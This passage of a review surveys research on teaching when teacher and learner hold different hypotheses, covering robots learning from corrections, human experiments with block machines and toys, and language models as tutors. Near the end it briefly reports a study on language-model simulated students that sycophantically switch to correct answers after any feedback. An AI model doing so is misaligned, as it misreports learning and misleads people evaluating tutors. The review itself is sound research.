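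Another twelve people corrected a robot that used this estimate and one that trusted every correction fully. The two performed about equally well when they had a feature for what was being corrected, but when they lacked one, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour. Participants also reported that it made fewer unwanted changes. They did not find it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which is unsurprising because a robot that disregards a correction does not learn what the person meant by it.

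According to Bobu and colleagues, the method's main limitation arises with richer hypothesis spaces. The more objectives a robot considers, the more likely one of them is to fit a demonstration by accident, so the robot needs many varied demonstrations to discover that no objective fits all of them. The method also cannot tell whether the robot lacks a feature or models people's behavior incorrectly. For example, a robot that assumes people take efficient routes might interpret the loops that Ho and colleagues' teachers made over safe tiles as a sign that its features are inadequate, when its only mistake was failing to recognize that the person was teaching.

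### Asking about neglected features

Later work lets robots do more than discount the input. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who demonstrates carrying a cup across a table while concentrating on keeping it upright. Her movements pass the laptop at various distances, and the robot cannot tell whether she doesn't mind how close the cup gets or wasn't paying attention to the laptop. In their model, each feature has its own β. If the β for the laptop is near zero, the demonstrations are equally likely whatever weight she gives to the laptop, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help.

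The robot therefore measures how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next. It compares that variation with simulations of agents whose reward does or does not depend on the feature, and it also uses a language model's estimate of which features are likely to matter for the task. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. Merker and colleagues report that the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted requests than with random requests or passive data collection. They tested the method in simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm.

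However, the laptop must already be on the robot's list of features before the robot can ask about it. Merker and colleagues assume that the designers or a language model has supplied a suitable list. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which studies how a robot should follow up after detecting a neglected feature, makes the same assumption. These methods can help when a person has demonstrated a feature poorly, but they do not enable the robot to discover a feature missing from its list.

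### The missing comparison with recursive learners

Nearly all of these studies treat the demonstrator as literal. Rane and colleagues' simulated walkers head for a goal, and Bobu and colleagues explicitly set aside the possibility that a person chooses her actions with the robot's response in mind. The expert in the five-cell example chooses a demonstration for its effect on the learner, but the learner doesn't know that. The results therefore measure how much a mismatch in hypothesis spaces hurts a literal learner, and leave open whether it would hurt a recursive learner more.

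Finding out would require an experiment that varies both whether the learner has the demonstrator's features and whether it interprets her behaviour as teaching. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment, though one may exist. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac come closest, since they compare a literal and a recursive robot, but both of their players know the full set of goals and the prior. They also leave out moves that would be very unlikely under every goal, such as putting a block far away from the others. They remark that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. One would expect a person to make such moves if their goal were missing from the robot's list.

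The machine with three blocks suggests that either the literal or the recursive learner could be more accurate. Suppose there is a fourth block, D, which the learner has not noticed, and the teacher shows her that A works. The literal learner assigns a probability of 1/3 to B also working, and the recursive learner assigns 1/5. The recursive learner is therefore closer to the truth about B if only A and D work, while the literal learner is closer if A, B and D all work. In both cases the true hypothesis is missing from the learner's list, but the demonstration fits the listed hypotheses well enough that a check like the one Bobu and colleagues propose would not detect the problem.

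## Experiments with human teachers and learners

Experimenters can't inspect a person's hypotheses directly, as a designer can with a robot. They therefore either choose a task that limits everyone to the same possible answers, or let learners form their own hypotheses and question them afterwards. Recursive models predict people's behaviour well in the first kind of task, but in the second, teachers often fail without noticing.

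### Tasks that fix the hypotheses

Shafto and colleagues ran the rectangle game with 73 students, 18 of whom began as teachers. The teachers saw 30 rectangles, one at a time, and for each they clicked on two points to help a learner find it. A green circle appeared if the point was inside the rectangle and a red cross if it was outside. After an adjustment for area, 87 per cent of the inside points were in the corners, where random clicking would have put 50 per cent. The researchers divided the space around each rectangle into three bands and found that 97 per cent of the outside points, again adjusted for area, fell in the nearest band.

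The same 18 students then became learners, along with 26 others who had not taught. They saw marked points, were told that a teacher had chosen the points, and drew the rectangle they thought the teacher had in mind. Given two points inside the rectangle, both groups tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners. The remaining 29 students had picked their points themselves, without seeing the rectangle, and their drawings showed no significant preference for corners.

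When one point was inside and one outside, though, only the students who had already taught put the inside point in a corner. Those who hadn't taught avoided the corners, as did the students who had picked their own points. Perhaps people need some practice teaching before they know what to expect from a teacher.

The game makes it easy to agree on the hypotheses, because every student looked through the rectangles before guessing any and so knew what shapes and sizes to expect. The learners also had no real teacher, since the experimenters generated the points that "the teacher" had supposedly chosen. People evidently choose and interpret examples much as the two equations of teaching predict, but the experiment did not test how well an actual pair would communicate.

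Another experiment in the same paper deliberately put some learners in a level mismatch. The category was "widgets", small boxes containing a line. The lines on the 27 cards were 8 to 22 mm long, most of them near the average of 14.5 mm. Twenty-eight students each picked three cards to teach someone the category. Nearly half chose one short line, one medium and one long, a mixture that a random draw of three cards produces less than one time in five.

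Another 84 people saw three cards and rated how likely various new lines were to be widgets. Some saw cards that a teacher had picked and others saw random cards. In each group, some heard the truth about where the cards came from and others heard the opposite.

People accepted a narrower range of lines when they believed a teacher had chosen the cards, whether or not this was true. The range was narrowest among people who saw random cards but thought a teacher had picked them. The model predicts this because a teacher would show the extremes of the category, so learners who believe a teacher chose the cards use the shortest and longest lines they see to judge its limits. But on average about half of the category lies outside the range of three random cards. Shafto and colleagues measured how widely people generalised, not how often they were right.

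Teachers and learners can also share more than a list of hypotheses. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach three short patterns of coloured beads by making one ten-bead necklace that contained all three. If the two colours are written as 0 and 1, and the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, the necklace 0000000111 also fits 13 wrong sets of patterns, while 0001100011 fits 46, so a recursive teacher prefers the first. A recursive model predicted people's necklaces better than a model that chose at random among the valid ones.

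Then 295 other people tried to work out the patterns from a single necklace, without knowing where it came from. They found the most patterns in necklaces made by human teachers, fewer in the recursive model's, and the fewest in random ones. The teachers seem to have expected learners to read from left to right. To teach 00, 100 and 101, they tended to make 0010010100, in which the three patterns appear one after another from the left. The model favoured 1000000101, which has 00 in the middle.

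Adding a left-to-right preference to the recursive model improved its predictions of the teachers' choices. This reading habit is another assumption that people share without working it out, and a formal description of the task can easily omit it. The task was still hard for learners, who found an average of 0.99 of the three patterns, slightly fewer than the 1.17 that a simulated literal learner found.

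### A machine that half the learners misunderstood

Learners could go wrong in many more ways in an experiment by Aboody and colleagues. It used a machine that starts when blocks B and E are both on top of it, regardless of whether blocks A, C and D are there too. Twenty people recruited online learned this rule, then each composed between 3 and 20 examples showing some blocks on the machine and whether it was running. They knew that their learners would start with no idea how the machine worked and would be tested. On average, they gave 8.2 examples and rated their confidence that a learner would grasp the rule at 6.05 out of 7. None of them gave a rating below 5.

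Ten learners studied each teacher's examples, 200 in all. Afterwards, only 104 of them could state the rule. Another 42 realised that the machine needed some combination of blocks but named the wrong one, and 45 gave the wrong kind of explanation. Some of these 45 thought the distance between the blocks mattered, and others thought the blocks had to spell an English word, as B and E do. The remaining nine learners gave uninformative answers.

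The learners also had to say, for each of the 31 possible combinations of blocks, whether the machine would run. Half of them made at most one mistake. The rest were right 70.6 per cent of the time, which Aboody and colleagues take as evidence of partial learning because it is well above chance. However, the machine runs for only the 8 combinations that contain both B and E, so someone who answered "off" every time would have scored 74 per cent.

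### What the teachers' examples could rule out

The teachers may have chosen poor examples, or they may have chosen good ones that didn't address what learners were thinking. To find out which, Aboody and colleagues fed each teacher's examples to a recursive model of a learner and varied its hypothesis space. The narrow space has only rules that join blocks with "and" or with "or", while the wider space also has rules that use both words, such as "B together with either E or C".

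With the narrow space, the model gave the true rule a probability above 95 per cent for 15 of the 20 teachers. With the wider space, it inferred the rule for only 5. Most teachers had therefore provided enough evidence for a learner with simple ideas about the machine, but too little for one with slightly more complicated ideas.

Suppose a teacher shows that B and E together start the machine, but that neither does alone. In the narrow space, these examples are a teaching set for "B and E". In the wider space, they also fit "B together with either E or C" and "either B and E together, or C".

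Aboody and colleagues conclude that the teachers did not supply enough examples to exclude all the possibilities. But for rules of this kind, the choice of examples mattered more than the number. A teacher could have excluded every mixture of "and" and "or" with just three:

- B and E together start the machine.
- A, B, C and D together do not.
- A, C, D and E together do not.

Under any rule built from "and" and "or", adding a block can never stop the machine. The top example therefore determines the result for every combination that contains both B and E. The middle example does the same for every combination without E, and the bottom one for every combination without B. If the teachers had thought of the rules in the wider space, they could have covered it with fewer examples than they gave. These three examples would not have helped the learners who were thinking about distances or English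 words.

### A small advantage for the recursive learner

Aboody and colleagues also ran the examples through a literal model, which kept every hypothesis that fitted the evidence. The table shows the number of teachers, out of 20, for whom each model gave the true rule a probability above 95 per cent.

| Learner | Narrow space | Wider space |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 15 | 5 |
| Literal | 13 | 2 |

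When the researchers lowered the threshold to 50 per cent, the two models gave identical results. The literal model needed one more example on average to pass 95 per cent. Its description implies that it spread its belief evenly over the rules that fitted the examples. If so, it could reach 50 per cent without reaching 95 only when exactly one rival rule remained. The recursive model's advantage would then come from the teachers whose examples left one rival rule, two in the narrow space and three in the wider one.

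Both models do much worse in the wider space, but the recursive one stays slightly ahead. In the invented example with three blocks, the recursive learner fell behind because B worked even though the teacher had not shown it. But in the experiment, the true rule is the strictest "and/or" rule consistent with B and E starting the machine, and every rival rule allows extra ways to start it. If the teacher doesn't show any of these, the recursive learner correctly takes that as evidence that they don't exist.

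The learner would be wrong to think E was essential if the machine also started with B and C, and the teacher had shown her only B and E because he never imagined that anyone would think that. Aboody and colleagues tested only one rule, so their results cannot show how often such cases arise. The groups were also small, so an advantage of two or three teachers out of twenty could easily disappear with a different group.

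The comparison also does not show whether people reason recursively or literally. The experiment had no group of learners who were told that the examples were random. The share of learners who stated the rule, 52 per cent, falls between the models' results for the two spaces, and either recursive or literal learners could have produced it with a suitable mixture of hypotheses.

### Narrowing what learners consider

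If the teachers had overlooked some of the learners' hypotheses, removing those hypotheses should make the same examples work better. In a second study, Aboody and colleagues gave the original examples to 200 new learners, who first saw how two other machines worked. One needed a particular block out of three to start, and the other needed three blocks out of six. Neither depended on the blocks' arrangement.

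| Learner's explanation | Without preparation | After seeing two other machines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 104 | 150 |
| Wrong combination of blocks | 42 | 39 |
| Wrong kind of explanation | 45 | 7 |
| Uninformative | 9 | 4 |

Three-quarters of the new learners stated the rule. Their average score on the 31 combinations was 92 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent in the earlier study. Improvement tended to be greatest for the teachers whose original learners had given the most explanations of the wrong kind, although this relationship was not quite statistically significant.

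This is the most direct evidence from people that a space mismatch can spoil teaching, because the examples stayed the same and only the learners' expectations changed. But it only partly supports the modelling. The preparation nearly eliminated ideas about distances and words, which neither of the model's spaces contained, but it barely changed the number of people who named the wrong combination of blocks, which is the mistake the model was built to explain. The two extra machines may also have helped just by giving learners practice.

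Aboody and colleagues point out that real learners probably think of new hypotheses as they go, some of which the examples may suggest, rather than starting with a long list and crossing them off. The study also leaves open why teachers missed so much. They may have been unable to imagine what a newcomer would think, or they may have imagined it but wrongly assumed that their examples had ruled it out. The researchers propose giving teachers a list of possible hypotheses and asking how likely a learner is to hold each one. If the teachers then judged correctly, their difficulty would be coming up with the hypotheses.

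### Children and the other things a toy can do

A teacher's omission can affect what learners do next as well as what they believe. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) studied this with preschool children and a new toy. When an adult deliberately demonstrates one function of the toy, children tend to stick to that function and explore the rest of the toy less than when the adult seems to trigger the same function by accident.

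A small calculation shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a child thinks a toy is equally likely to just squeak or to both squeak and light up. Suppose also that if the toy does both and an adult sets it off by accident, the squeak alone, the light alone and both together each have a probability of 1/3. A child who sees only the squeak after an accident then gives the light a probability of 1/4. If the toy does both, a recursive teacher with α = 1 would demonstrate the squeak alone only one time in nine. A child who expects such a teacher and sees only the squeak therefore gives the light a probability of 1/10, and has less reason to look for it.

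The child saves time if the adult has demonstrated everything worth finding, but may never find the light if the adult doesn't know about it or thinks it too obvious to mention. She cannot tell from the demonstration alone which is true, and she may stop exploring and so lose the chance to correct the mistake.

Babies may make a similar error. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment by Topál and colleagues in which ten-month-olds watched an adult repeatedly hide a toy under one container, then hide it under another. The babies often kept searching under the first container. They did so more when the adult had called their name and looked back and forth between them and the container, as people do when they teach. One explanation is that the babies took the repeated hiding as a lesson about where the toy belonged.

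This tendency does not appear in every setting. Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning*, showed children aged three to seven videos of adults using virtual toys, each with four hidden functions. One adult announced that she would show how her toy worked, and the other triggered a function by accident. The researchers expected the children to explore the toys differently afterwards, as in earlier studies, but did not find this pattern in the online task.

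Children can also take account of a teacher's shortcomings. Bass and colleagues showed children one teacher who gave three pupils identical advice about their drawings and another who gave each pupil different advice, then asked which teacher was not thinking carefully about the pupils. Children who were better at reasoning about other people's beliefs answered more accurately, even after the researchers controlled for age. In *Do You Know What I Know?*, a teacher overestimated, underestimated or correctly judged how well six- to eight-year-olds had done in a picture-matching game, and the children used the teacher's opinion of them when making choices. A learner who notices that her teacher has misjudged her has reason to infer less from what the teacher leaves out.

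### Tutors and the limits of laboratory tasks

The teachers in the block-machine experiments never met their learners and couldn't ask them anything. Ordinary teachers can ask questions, but they can still misjudge what their learners know. Aboody and colleagues describe a study by Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004) in which college students tutored thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds about blood circulation. Each session lasted one and a half to two hours, and both sides were free to ask questions. The tutors still tended to overestimate how much their pupils knew by the end. They sometimes failed to notice a pupil's misconception, or noticed it but failed to identify or correct it.

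The tutors' mistakes don't seem to come from a general reluctance to ask. *Ask or Tell* describes two experiments in which people taught a student to build a tower of coloured blocks, dividing their efforts between questions and instructions. Compared with a computer teacher that balanced the two optimally, people favoured questions and put more effort into establishing common ground, even when it cost them money. But a question can reveal only what the teacher thinks to ask about, so a tutor who has never imagined a pupil's picture of the heart may not ask anything that would bring it out.

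Too much happens in a two-hour tutoring session for anyone to say exactly which hypotheses the pupil had in mind or which remark failed to exclude them. In a laboratory task such as the rectangle game, an experimenter can calculate the best possible example and compare it with what people chose, but only because everyone knows that the answer is a rectangle. The gridworld demonstrations had a similar restriction, since every colour was either safe or penalised. Good performance in these tasks shows that people can reason recursively about alternatives they know, but not that they can work out what alternatives someone else has in mind.

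The block machine lies between these extremes, and its results could either exaggerate or understate the difficulty of ordinary teaching. Its teachers were recruited online and had no pupils to watch, so they could not adjust their examples in response to feedback, unlike participants in the experiments in Chen, Palacci and colleagues' *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching*. The online format may also have prevented them from giving some useful examples, such as the same two blocks placed at different distances. On the other hand, they had only five blocks and one short rule to explain, while pupils learning about the heart can misunderstand it in far more ways.

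Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Show or Tell?* that laboratory studies of teaching often ensure that teacher and learner see the same things, although teachers and learners may not notice the same aspects of the world. They found that demonstrations held up better than explanations when the two perceived different things. The effect of a mismatch may therefore depend on the teaching method, and a task that allows only one method cannot reveal this.

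### Teaching something that is not quite true

In all the models so far, a teacher chooses among examples that fit the truth. But schoolteachers often teach approximations, such as Newton's mechanics, which fails at very high speeds, or a simple picture of the atom that physicists abandoned long ago. In *Rational Teachers Should ‘Lie’ to Bounded Students*, Ham, Arumugam and colleagues ask when a helpful teacher would prefer such an approximation.

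The standard model never does. If an example contradicts the truth, a learner who sees it gives the truth a probability of zero, and the model treats this as the worst possible result. Ham and colleagues instead give each mistaken belief its own cost, so that some errors are better than others. They also suppose that changing one's beliefs takes effort. Their teacher chooses examples so as to minimise

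λ × (expected cost of the learner's errors) + I(D; H)

Here I(D; H) is the mutual information between the examples D and the hypotheses H, which measures how much the examples change the learner's beliefs on average. A low λ represents a learner who finds such changes hard.

Their simulation has three hypotheses about space: it is flat, it curves like the surface of a ball, or it follows a general geometry that allows both of these and more. The teacher can say that the angles of a triangle add up to exactly 180 degrees, to more, or to less. All three statements are compatible with general geometry, but flat space allows only "exactly 180" and ball-like space allows only "more". The simulation assigns a penalty of 0.5 for believing that space is flat when it isn't, and 2 for believing that it isn't flat when it is.

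The effect of these penalties is easiest to see with a literal learner who starts by giving flat space and general geometry equal probability and assumes that the teacher picks at random among true statements. If she hears "exactly 180", she gives flat space a probability of 3/4 and general geometry 1/4. The table shows her expected penalty after each statement, using the values that Ham and colleagues assign.

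| Truth | "Exactly 180" | "More than 180" | "Less than 180" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Like a ball | 0.875 | 0.5 | 2 |
| General | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.983 | 1.333 |

A teacher who always picks the best statement for the truth has an average loss of 0.333. A teacher who has to say the same thing in every case does best with "exactly 180", for an average loss of 0.583. Matching the statement to the truth lowers the average loss by 0.25 but adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the effort term. If these were the teacher's only two options, he should say "exactly 180" every time unless λ is above about 4.4.

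The full simulations follow a similar pattern. With a low λ, the teacher always says "exactly 180", even when space is ball-like and this is false. As λ rises, the teacher increasingly says "more than 180", and with a high λ it says only what is true. Graded costs alone did not produce this result. Ham and colleagues also had to drop the standard model's fixed limits on how often the teacher uses each example overall.

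These results come entirely from simulations, so they don't show whether real teachers simplify for this reason. They also depend on penalties that the researchers chose to reflect the intuition that oversimplifying is better than overgeneralising. In the calculation with the literal learner, the approximation helps only because she takes it more or less at face value. If she knew that her teacher would say "exactly 180" whatever the truth was, she would have no reason to change her beliefs.

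The simulated learner starts with all three geometries as hypotheses, and the teacher only shifts the learner's beliefs among them. Ham and colleagues note that human teachers often try to change the hypothesis space itself, for example by giving learners an abstraction they can apply to new problems. Their model cannot yet represent this kind of teaching because it assumes a fixed hypothesis space.

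## Tests of teachers and learners that infer each other's assumptions

A teacher has to find out what a learner has in mind before he can change it. He can list the kinds of learner he might be facing, give each a probability, and revise the probabilities as he sees how the learner responds. A learner can do the same with the kinds of teacher she might have.

The list can help even before anyone responds. In the machine example, the teacher of h2 who overlooked h1 chose between blocks A and B at random. Suppose he allows a 1 per cent chance that the learner is also considering h1. Block B would convince the learner of h2 in either case, while block A would leave a learner who is considering h1 with a probability of only 1/3 for h2. If the teacher always picks the example with the best expected result, he will show B every time, and a recursive learner will infer h2.

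### A teacher with several models of the learner

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) simulated teachers of this kind in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*. A person teaches a robot to sort objects into bins, and the reward for putting an object in a bin depends on features such as the distance between them and whether their shapes match. The robot is a literal learner that uses inverse planning. Each time the teacher picks up an object, the robot indicates the bin it expects the object to go in, moving faster the more confident it is.

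The *uncertainty-aware* teacher keeps several models of the robot, each with its own prior and set of features. When the robot predicts a bin, the teacher multiplies the probability of each model by the chance that a robot fitting that model would have made that prediction at that speed. She then works out what each modelled robot would learn from seeing the object go into the right bin. She picks the next example that gives the best performance averaged over all the models.

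In one test, the robot lacked one of three features. The teacher considered four models of the robot, one with every feature and three that each lacked a different feature. She initially thought the complete model was ten times as likely as any other, so the correct model started with a probability of 1/13. If, to use invented figures, each prediction the robot makes has a probability of 0.8 under the correct model and 0.2 under the others, the correct model's probability rises to 0.25 after one prediction, 0.57 after two and 0.84 after three.

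Huang and colleagues compared this teacher with two simpler ones. An *iterative* teacher kept a single estimate of the robot's beliefs and corrected it only when feedback contradicted a prediction. The other chose examples at random. Besides the missing feature, they tested a robot with a strongly biased prior and one that learned a separate rule for each bin, although the true rule covered all the bins together.

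Feedback improved teaching only when the robot had a biased prior. In the other two cases, no examples could teach the robot the task, because the correct rule was outside its hypothesis space. Feedback still kept teachers from greatly overestimating what the robot had learned. The uncertainty-aware teacher soon identified the right model, so she could tell which feature was missing and when to stop.

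In every test, one of the teacher's models of the robot was correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a strong assumption, but consider it reasonable when the features are easy to interpret, because a teacher could then consider every possible subset of them. Three features have eight subsets, but the teacher's list contained only four. If the robot had lacked two features, she would still have divided all her probability among those four incorrect models and favoured whichever best predicted the robot's guesses.

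### What people do with feedback

Huang and colleagues also asked 87 online participants to teach an animated character to sort two rings of objects into three bins. Objects on the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Some characters started with no preference among the rules, some strongly expected every object to go in the nearest bin, and some could not perceive shape. Participants taught first without feedback and then with it.

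With feedback, people showed the biased character more objects from the outer ring, and it learned significantly more. The character with no preference did no better than before. The character that couldn't perceive shape did significantly worse. People gave it more examples, because they kept showing it the outer ring until they realised it couldn't learn that rule. The extra examples may have caused this decline, because a learner that can't perceive shape has to explain them by distance, which could interfere with what it has learned about the inner ring.

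Feedback always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement with the biased character. But practice alone would presumably have helped with the unbiased character too.

The researchers then used a real robot that turned its head towards the bin it expected, without telling the 17 student teachers what the movement meant. Nine students worked it out, and their robot learned more when it gave feedback. The others thought the robot was watching where the object came from or nodding in acknowledgement, and their robot did not learn more with feedback. Almost nobody noticed that the speed of the movement varied. The groups were small, but the result suggests that the teacher and robot must also interpret the feedback in the same way.

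Chen and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model to describe a teacher who infers a learner's background knowledge while the learner infers the concept. They tested the model in two experiments with 312 adults. Teachers chose examples to suit the learner's background knowledge and changed their choices in response to feedback. Learners gave more feedback when the examples didn't fit what they already knew. A teacher who expects this can also learn from silence, because it suggests that the examples fit.

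### Learning a teacher's habits

The learner has to work out how her teacher chooses examples, either by calculating from an assumed hypothesis space or by looking at how teachers have chosen before. The second method can account for hypotheses the teacher overlooks, even if the learner doesn't know what they are. In the machine example, past lessons would show that the teacher who overlooks h1 chooses A half the time when A and B both work. A learner who used that figure would have the correct likelihood for h2.

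*Pedagogical learning* partly does this, using rules for text. Thirty-nine people gave examples to teach four rules: a string consists of three or more a's, has exactly five digits, ends in s, or is enclosed in square brackets. They gave between 1 and 13 examples per rule and mislabelled 6.6 per cent of them.

People often gave a string that fitted the rule, then a slightly altered version that didn't, such as 12345 followed by 1234. When the researchers grouped similar strings, each set of examples contained 3.27 groups on average, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Of the 130 groups, 102 began with a string that fitted the rule. A learner who treats examples as independent random draws can't use any of these patterns.

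The recursive learner in the paper uses human data only to determine which sets of examples a teacher might give. It uses the teaching equations to calculate how a teacher would choose among those sets, with an added preference for few, short examples. In the best case, it gave the correct rule a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the literal learner. At worst, the two did about equally well, as they did whenever α was 1.

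This comparison does not show whether the advantage would hold in a large hypothesis space, because the learners considered only three candidates for each rule. Even with three, the researchers had to collect new examples from people teaching the two wrong candidates, since a recursive learner needs to know what a teacher would show if one of those were true. They could not do this for every possible rule, so a larger space would need a model that predicts how people teach rules missing from the data.

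When the researchers showed the original examples to other people, some thought of rules that the artificial learners never considered, such as that the five digits had to be in increasing order. Records of real teaching could help here. If people often choose 12345 just because it is easy to type, a learner who knows this will not infer much from the order of the digits. A teacher derived from the equations would have avoided that example if it had known about the rival rule.

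In *That'll Teach 'em*, Bass, Shafto and Bonawitz found that adults can pick up a teacher's habits quickly. Their 150 participants watched three teachers introduce a child to a toy with four working buttons. One teacher demonstrated everything, another demonstrated one function and encouraged the child to look for more, and the third demonstrated nothing. The participants then imagined that the last teacher they had watched was showing them one function of a new toy, and guessed how many functions the toy had.

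| What the teacher had demonstrated before | Average guess for the new toy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.92 |
| One function | 4.20 |
| Nothing | 5.72 |

A recursive learner who always expects a thorough teacher would give a low number in all three cases. These participants took an omission as strong evidence only when the teacher didn't usually leave things out. But they could learn what each teacher left out because they already knew everything the first toy could do. A learner who has seen only what the teacher chose to show can't tell a thorough teacher from one who omits things.

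The children in *Do You Know What I Know?* tended to choose easier games than the teacher recommended when she had overestimated them, and harder ones when she had underestimated them. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) extends this approach to the teacher's motives. It models a teacher who maximises τ times the benefit to the student plus (1 − τ) times the teacher's own benefit. A learner can consider several values of τ, so it does not have to assume from the start that the teacher is trying to help.

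### Language models as teachers

Researchers have begun to test whether large language models, which many students now use as tutors, can work out what a student has misunderstood. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) introduces a set of such tests called AdapT. The student guesses the answer to each problem before the teacher reveals it, and the teacher can use the guess to infer what the student believes.

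In one test, the teacher explains how to add and multiply fractions. Some simulated students wrongly extend the method for addition to multiplication. To compute 1/2 × 1/6, such a student converts 1/2 to 3/6, multiplies the numerators and keeps the denominator, giving 3/6. Seeing the correct answer, 1/12, might lead the student to think that the method fails only when the denominators differ. A good next example is therefore 1/5 × 2/5 = 2/25, where the denominators are the same.

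Ross and Andreas built a probabilistic teacher, AToM, that works in two steps. It finds the type of student most likely to have made the guesses so far, then picks the example that would most increase that student's belief in the truth. It uses only the most likely type at each step, whereas the uncertainty-aware teacher of Huang and colleagues averages over the possible types.

The simulated students learned fractions, past tenses of English verbs or a numerical function. AToM taught them almost as well as a teacher that knew their type in advance. The language model was a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and its prompt described the possible concepts and types of student. It did better than random examples but worse than both AToM and a probabilistic teacher that guessed the student's type at the start and never revised that guess.

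GPT-4 often failed to identify which type of student it was teaching. In the function task, which had two types, its accuracy when asked at the end of the lesson fell from 64.2 per cent after 10 examples to 53.5 per cent after 40. By then, many students had learned the correct answer, and GPT-4 seems to have given too much weight to their recent, correct replies. In the verb task, where students were still making mistakes at the end, it identified every student's type.

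Ross and Andreas then tested people on the function task. Participants had to work out when a "mystery machine" gave an output and how it calculated it. A hint from a fictional "Dr. Smith" gave each participant one correct belief and one false one. AToM identified which false belief they had 71 per cent of the time and GPT-4 did so 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Yet people learned about equally well from both, scoring about a third higher than people who saw random examples.

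GPT-4 must therefore have helped people in some way other than by accurately diagnosing their mistakes. Ross and Andreas noticed that it started with numbers near zero, which make it easier to work out the formula for a line, while AToM started with large numbers because they ruled out more hypotheses. AToM had the right list of misconceptions but didn't account for which numbers people find easier to learn from. Combining the two teachers didn't improve on either.

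Newer language models infer a learner's knowledge much better, at least when the task defines exactly what she might be missing. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models released as late as 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The teacher sees a map of places worth different numbers of points and the route a learner took from top to bottom. The learner knows only some of the connections between places and takes the best route she knows. The teacher may reveal one connection to help her find a better route.

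For example, suppose a learner takes a route on the left worth 2 points. On the right is a place worth 1 point, which leads on to one worth 9 and another worth 8. If she had known the way to the right-hand place and either onward connection, she would have gone right. Five of the eight combinations of these three connections that she might know fit her choice. If all five are equally likely, revealing the way to the right-hand place gains her 4.6 points on average. Revealing the connection to the 9, as a teacher who simply pointed to the highest rewards would do, gains her only 1.6.

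Harootonian and colleagues ran each language model about 30 to 40 times, on 40 maps per run. Most models scored close to an ideal Bayesian teacher that does this calculation. The ideal teacher also fit most models' choices better than rules such as pointing to large rewards, which many human teachers had followed in an earlier experiment with the same maps. A few models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, had more mixed results.

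The researchers also tried to improve the models' teaching by having some of them, during training, first mark three connections that the learner probably did not know. This exercise had helped people, even after it ended. The language models marked suitable connections, but their later teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of such tutors, argues that a tutor's picture of a student should be judged by whether it changes what the tutor does. By that test, the exercise was of little use to these models, though many of them were already teaching well.

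Each map had a new learner, and the models received no feedback on whether their advice had worked. The experiment therefore tests how well a model can infer a learner's knowledge from one piece of behaviour, but not whether it revises a mistaken inference. Learners could be unaware of some true connections, but they never believed in connections that did not exist, and they wanted only points.

### Experts whose students see things differently

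In the tests so far, the teacher had to find out what the student believed. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) studies teachers and students who disagree about which things are alike. Each has a grid of the same items, with similar items close together, but some items are in different places on the two grids. The teacher labels one example of each category, and a simulated student gives every other item the label of the nearest example. An item in the middle of a category on the teacher's grid may be among the members of another category on the student's grid.

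The researchers measured how closely the two grids agreed. They also varied how often the teacher was wrong about the labels, calculating the effects of these errors after the experiment. With 480 human students and machine teachers, students generally did better when the grids agreed more. A teacher with an alignment of 0.3 who knew every label produced about the same results as one with an alignment of 0.8 who got 40 per cent of the labels wrong.

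But some participants didn't follow the nearest-example rule. When each category was a column of the grid, several labelled the items in tile-like patterns. They seem to have strongly expected that the categories would not be columns, so aligning the grids would not have been enough to correct their mistakes.

In further simulations, a teacher who could infer how each student's grid was arranged taught a single student well, but did much worse as the class grew and the students' grids became more varied. Another approach, matching each student with a teacher whose grid was suitable, generally worked better than assigning teachers at random. The best students also did better than they would have with the most accurate teacher. Matching needs no feedback during a lesson, but someone first has to measure how each student sees the items.

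A more accurate teacher isn't always better for a language model either. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), language models learned to ask informative questions by imitating a Bayesian program. The program's choice of questions was its most useful contribution. In a task about decoding circuits, replacing the program's approximate calculations with exact ones made its students worse. They imitated its questions well but failed to give the right answer once those questions had narrowed the possibilities. Students that imitated another language model learned to produce well-formed exchanges but solved almost none of the problems.

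Language models can also simulate human students in tests of tutors, but they may make a tutor seem better than it is. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) requires a faithful simulated student to correct a mistake only when the feedback addresses the misconception behind it. A model that can already produce the correct answer may switch to it after any feedback, so a tutor that misidentified the misconception would still appear to have taught the student something.

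### A learner who is not on the list

These methods use different kinds of feedback, and each fails in its own way when the true answer is missing from its list.

| Method | What it needs to observe | What happens if the truth is not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-aware teacher (Huang and colleagues) | A prediction from the learner before each example | The teacher favours the listed learner that fits least badly |
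| AToM (Ross and Andreas) | A guess from the student before each answer | It teaches whichever listed type fits best |
| Ideal map teacher (Harootonian and colleagues) | One route taken by the learner | It explains a false belief as a missing connection |
| Learning from past lessons (Bass and colleagues) | Earlier lessons for which the learner knows the full truth | The learner applies old habits to a teacher who has changed |

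The quizzing method of Dasgupta and colleagues does not need a list of possible learners, but it has to test the learner on every item, and the learner's hypothesis space must contain the true hypothesis.

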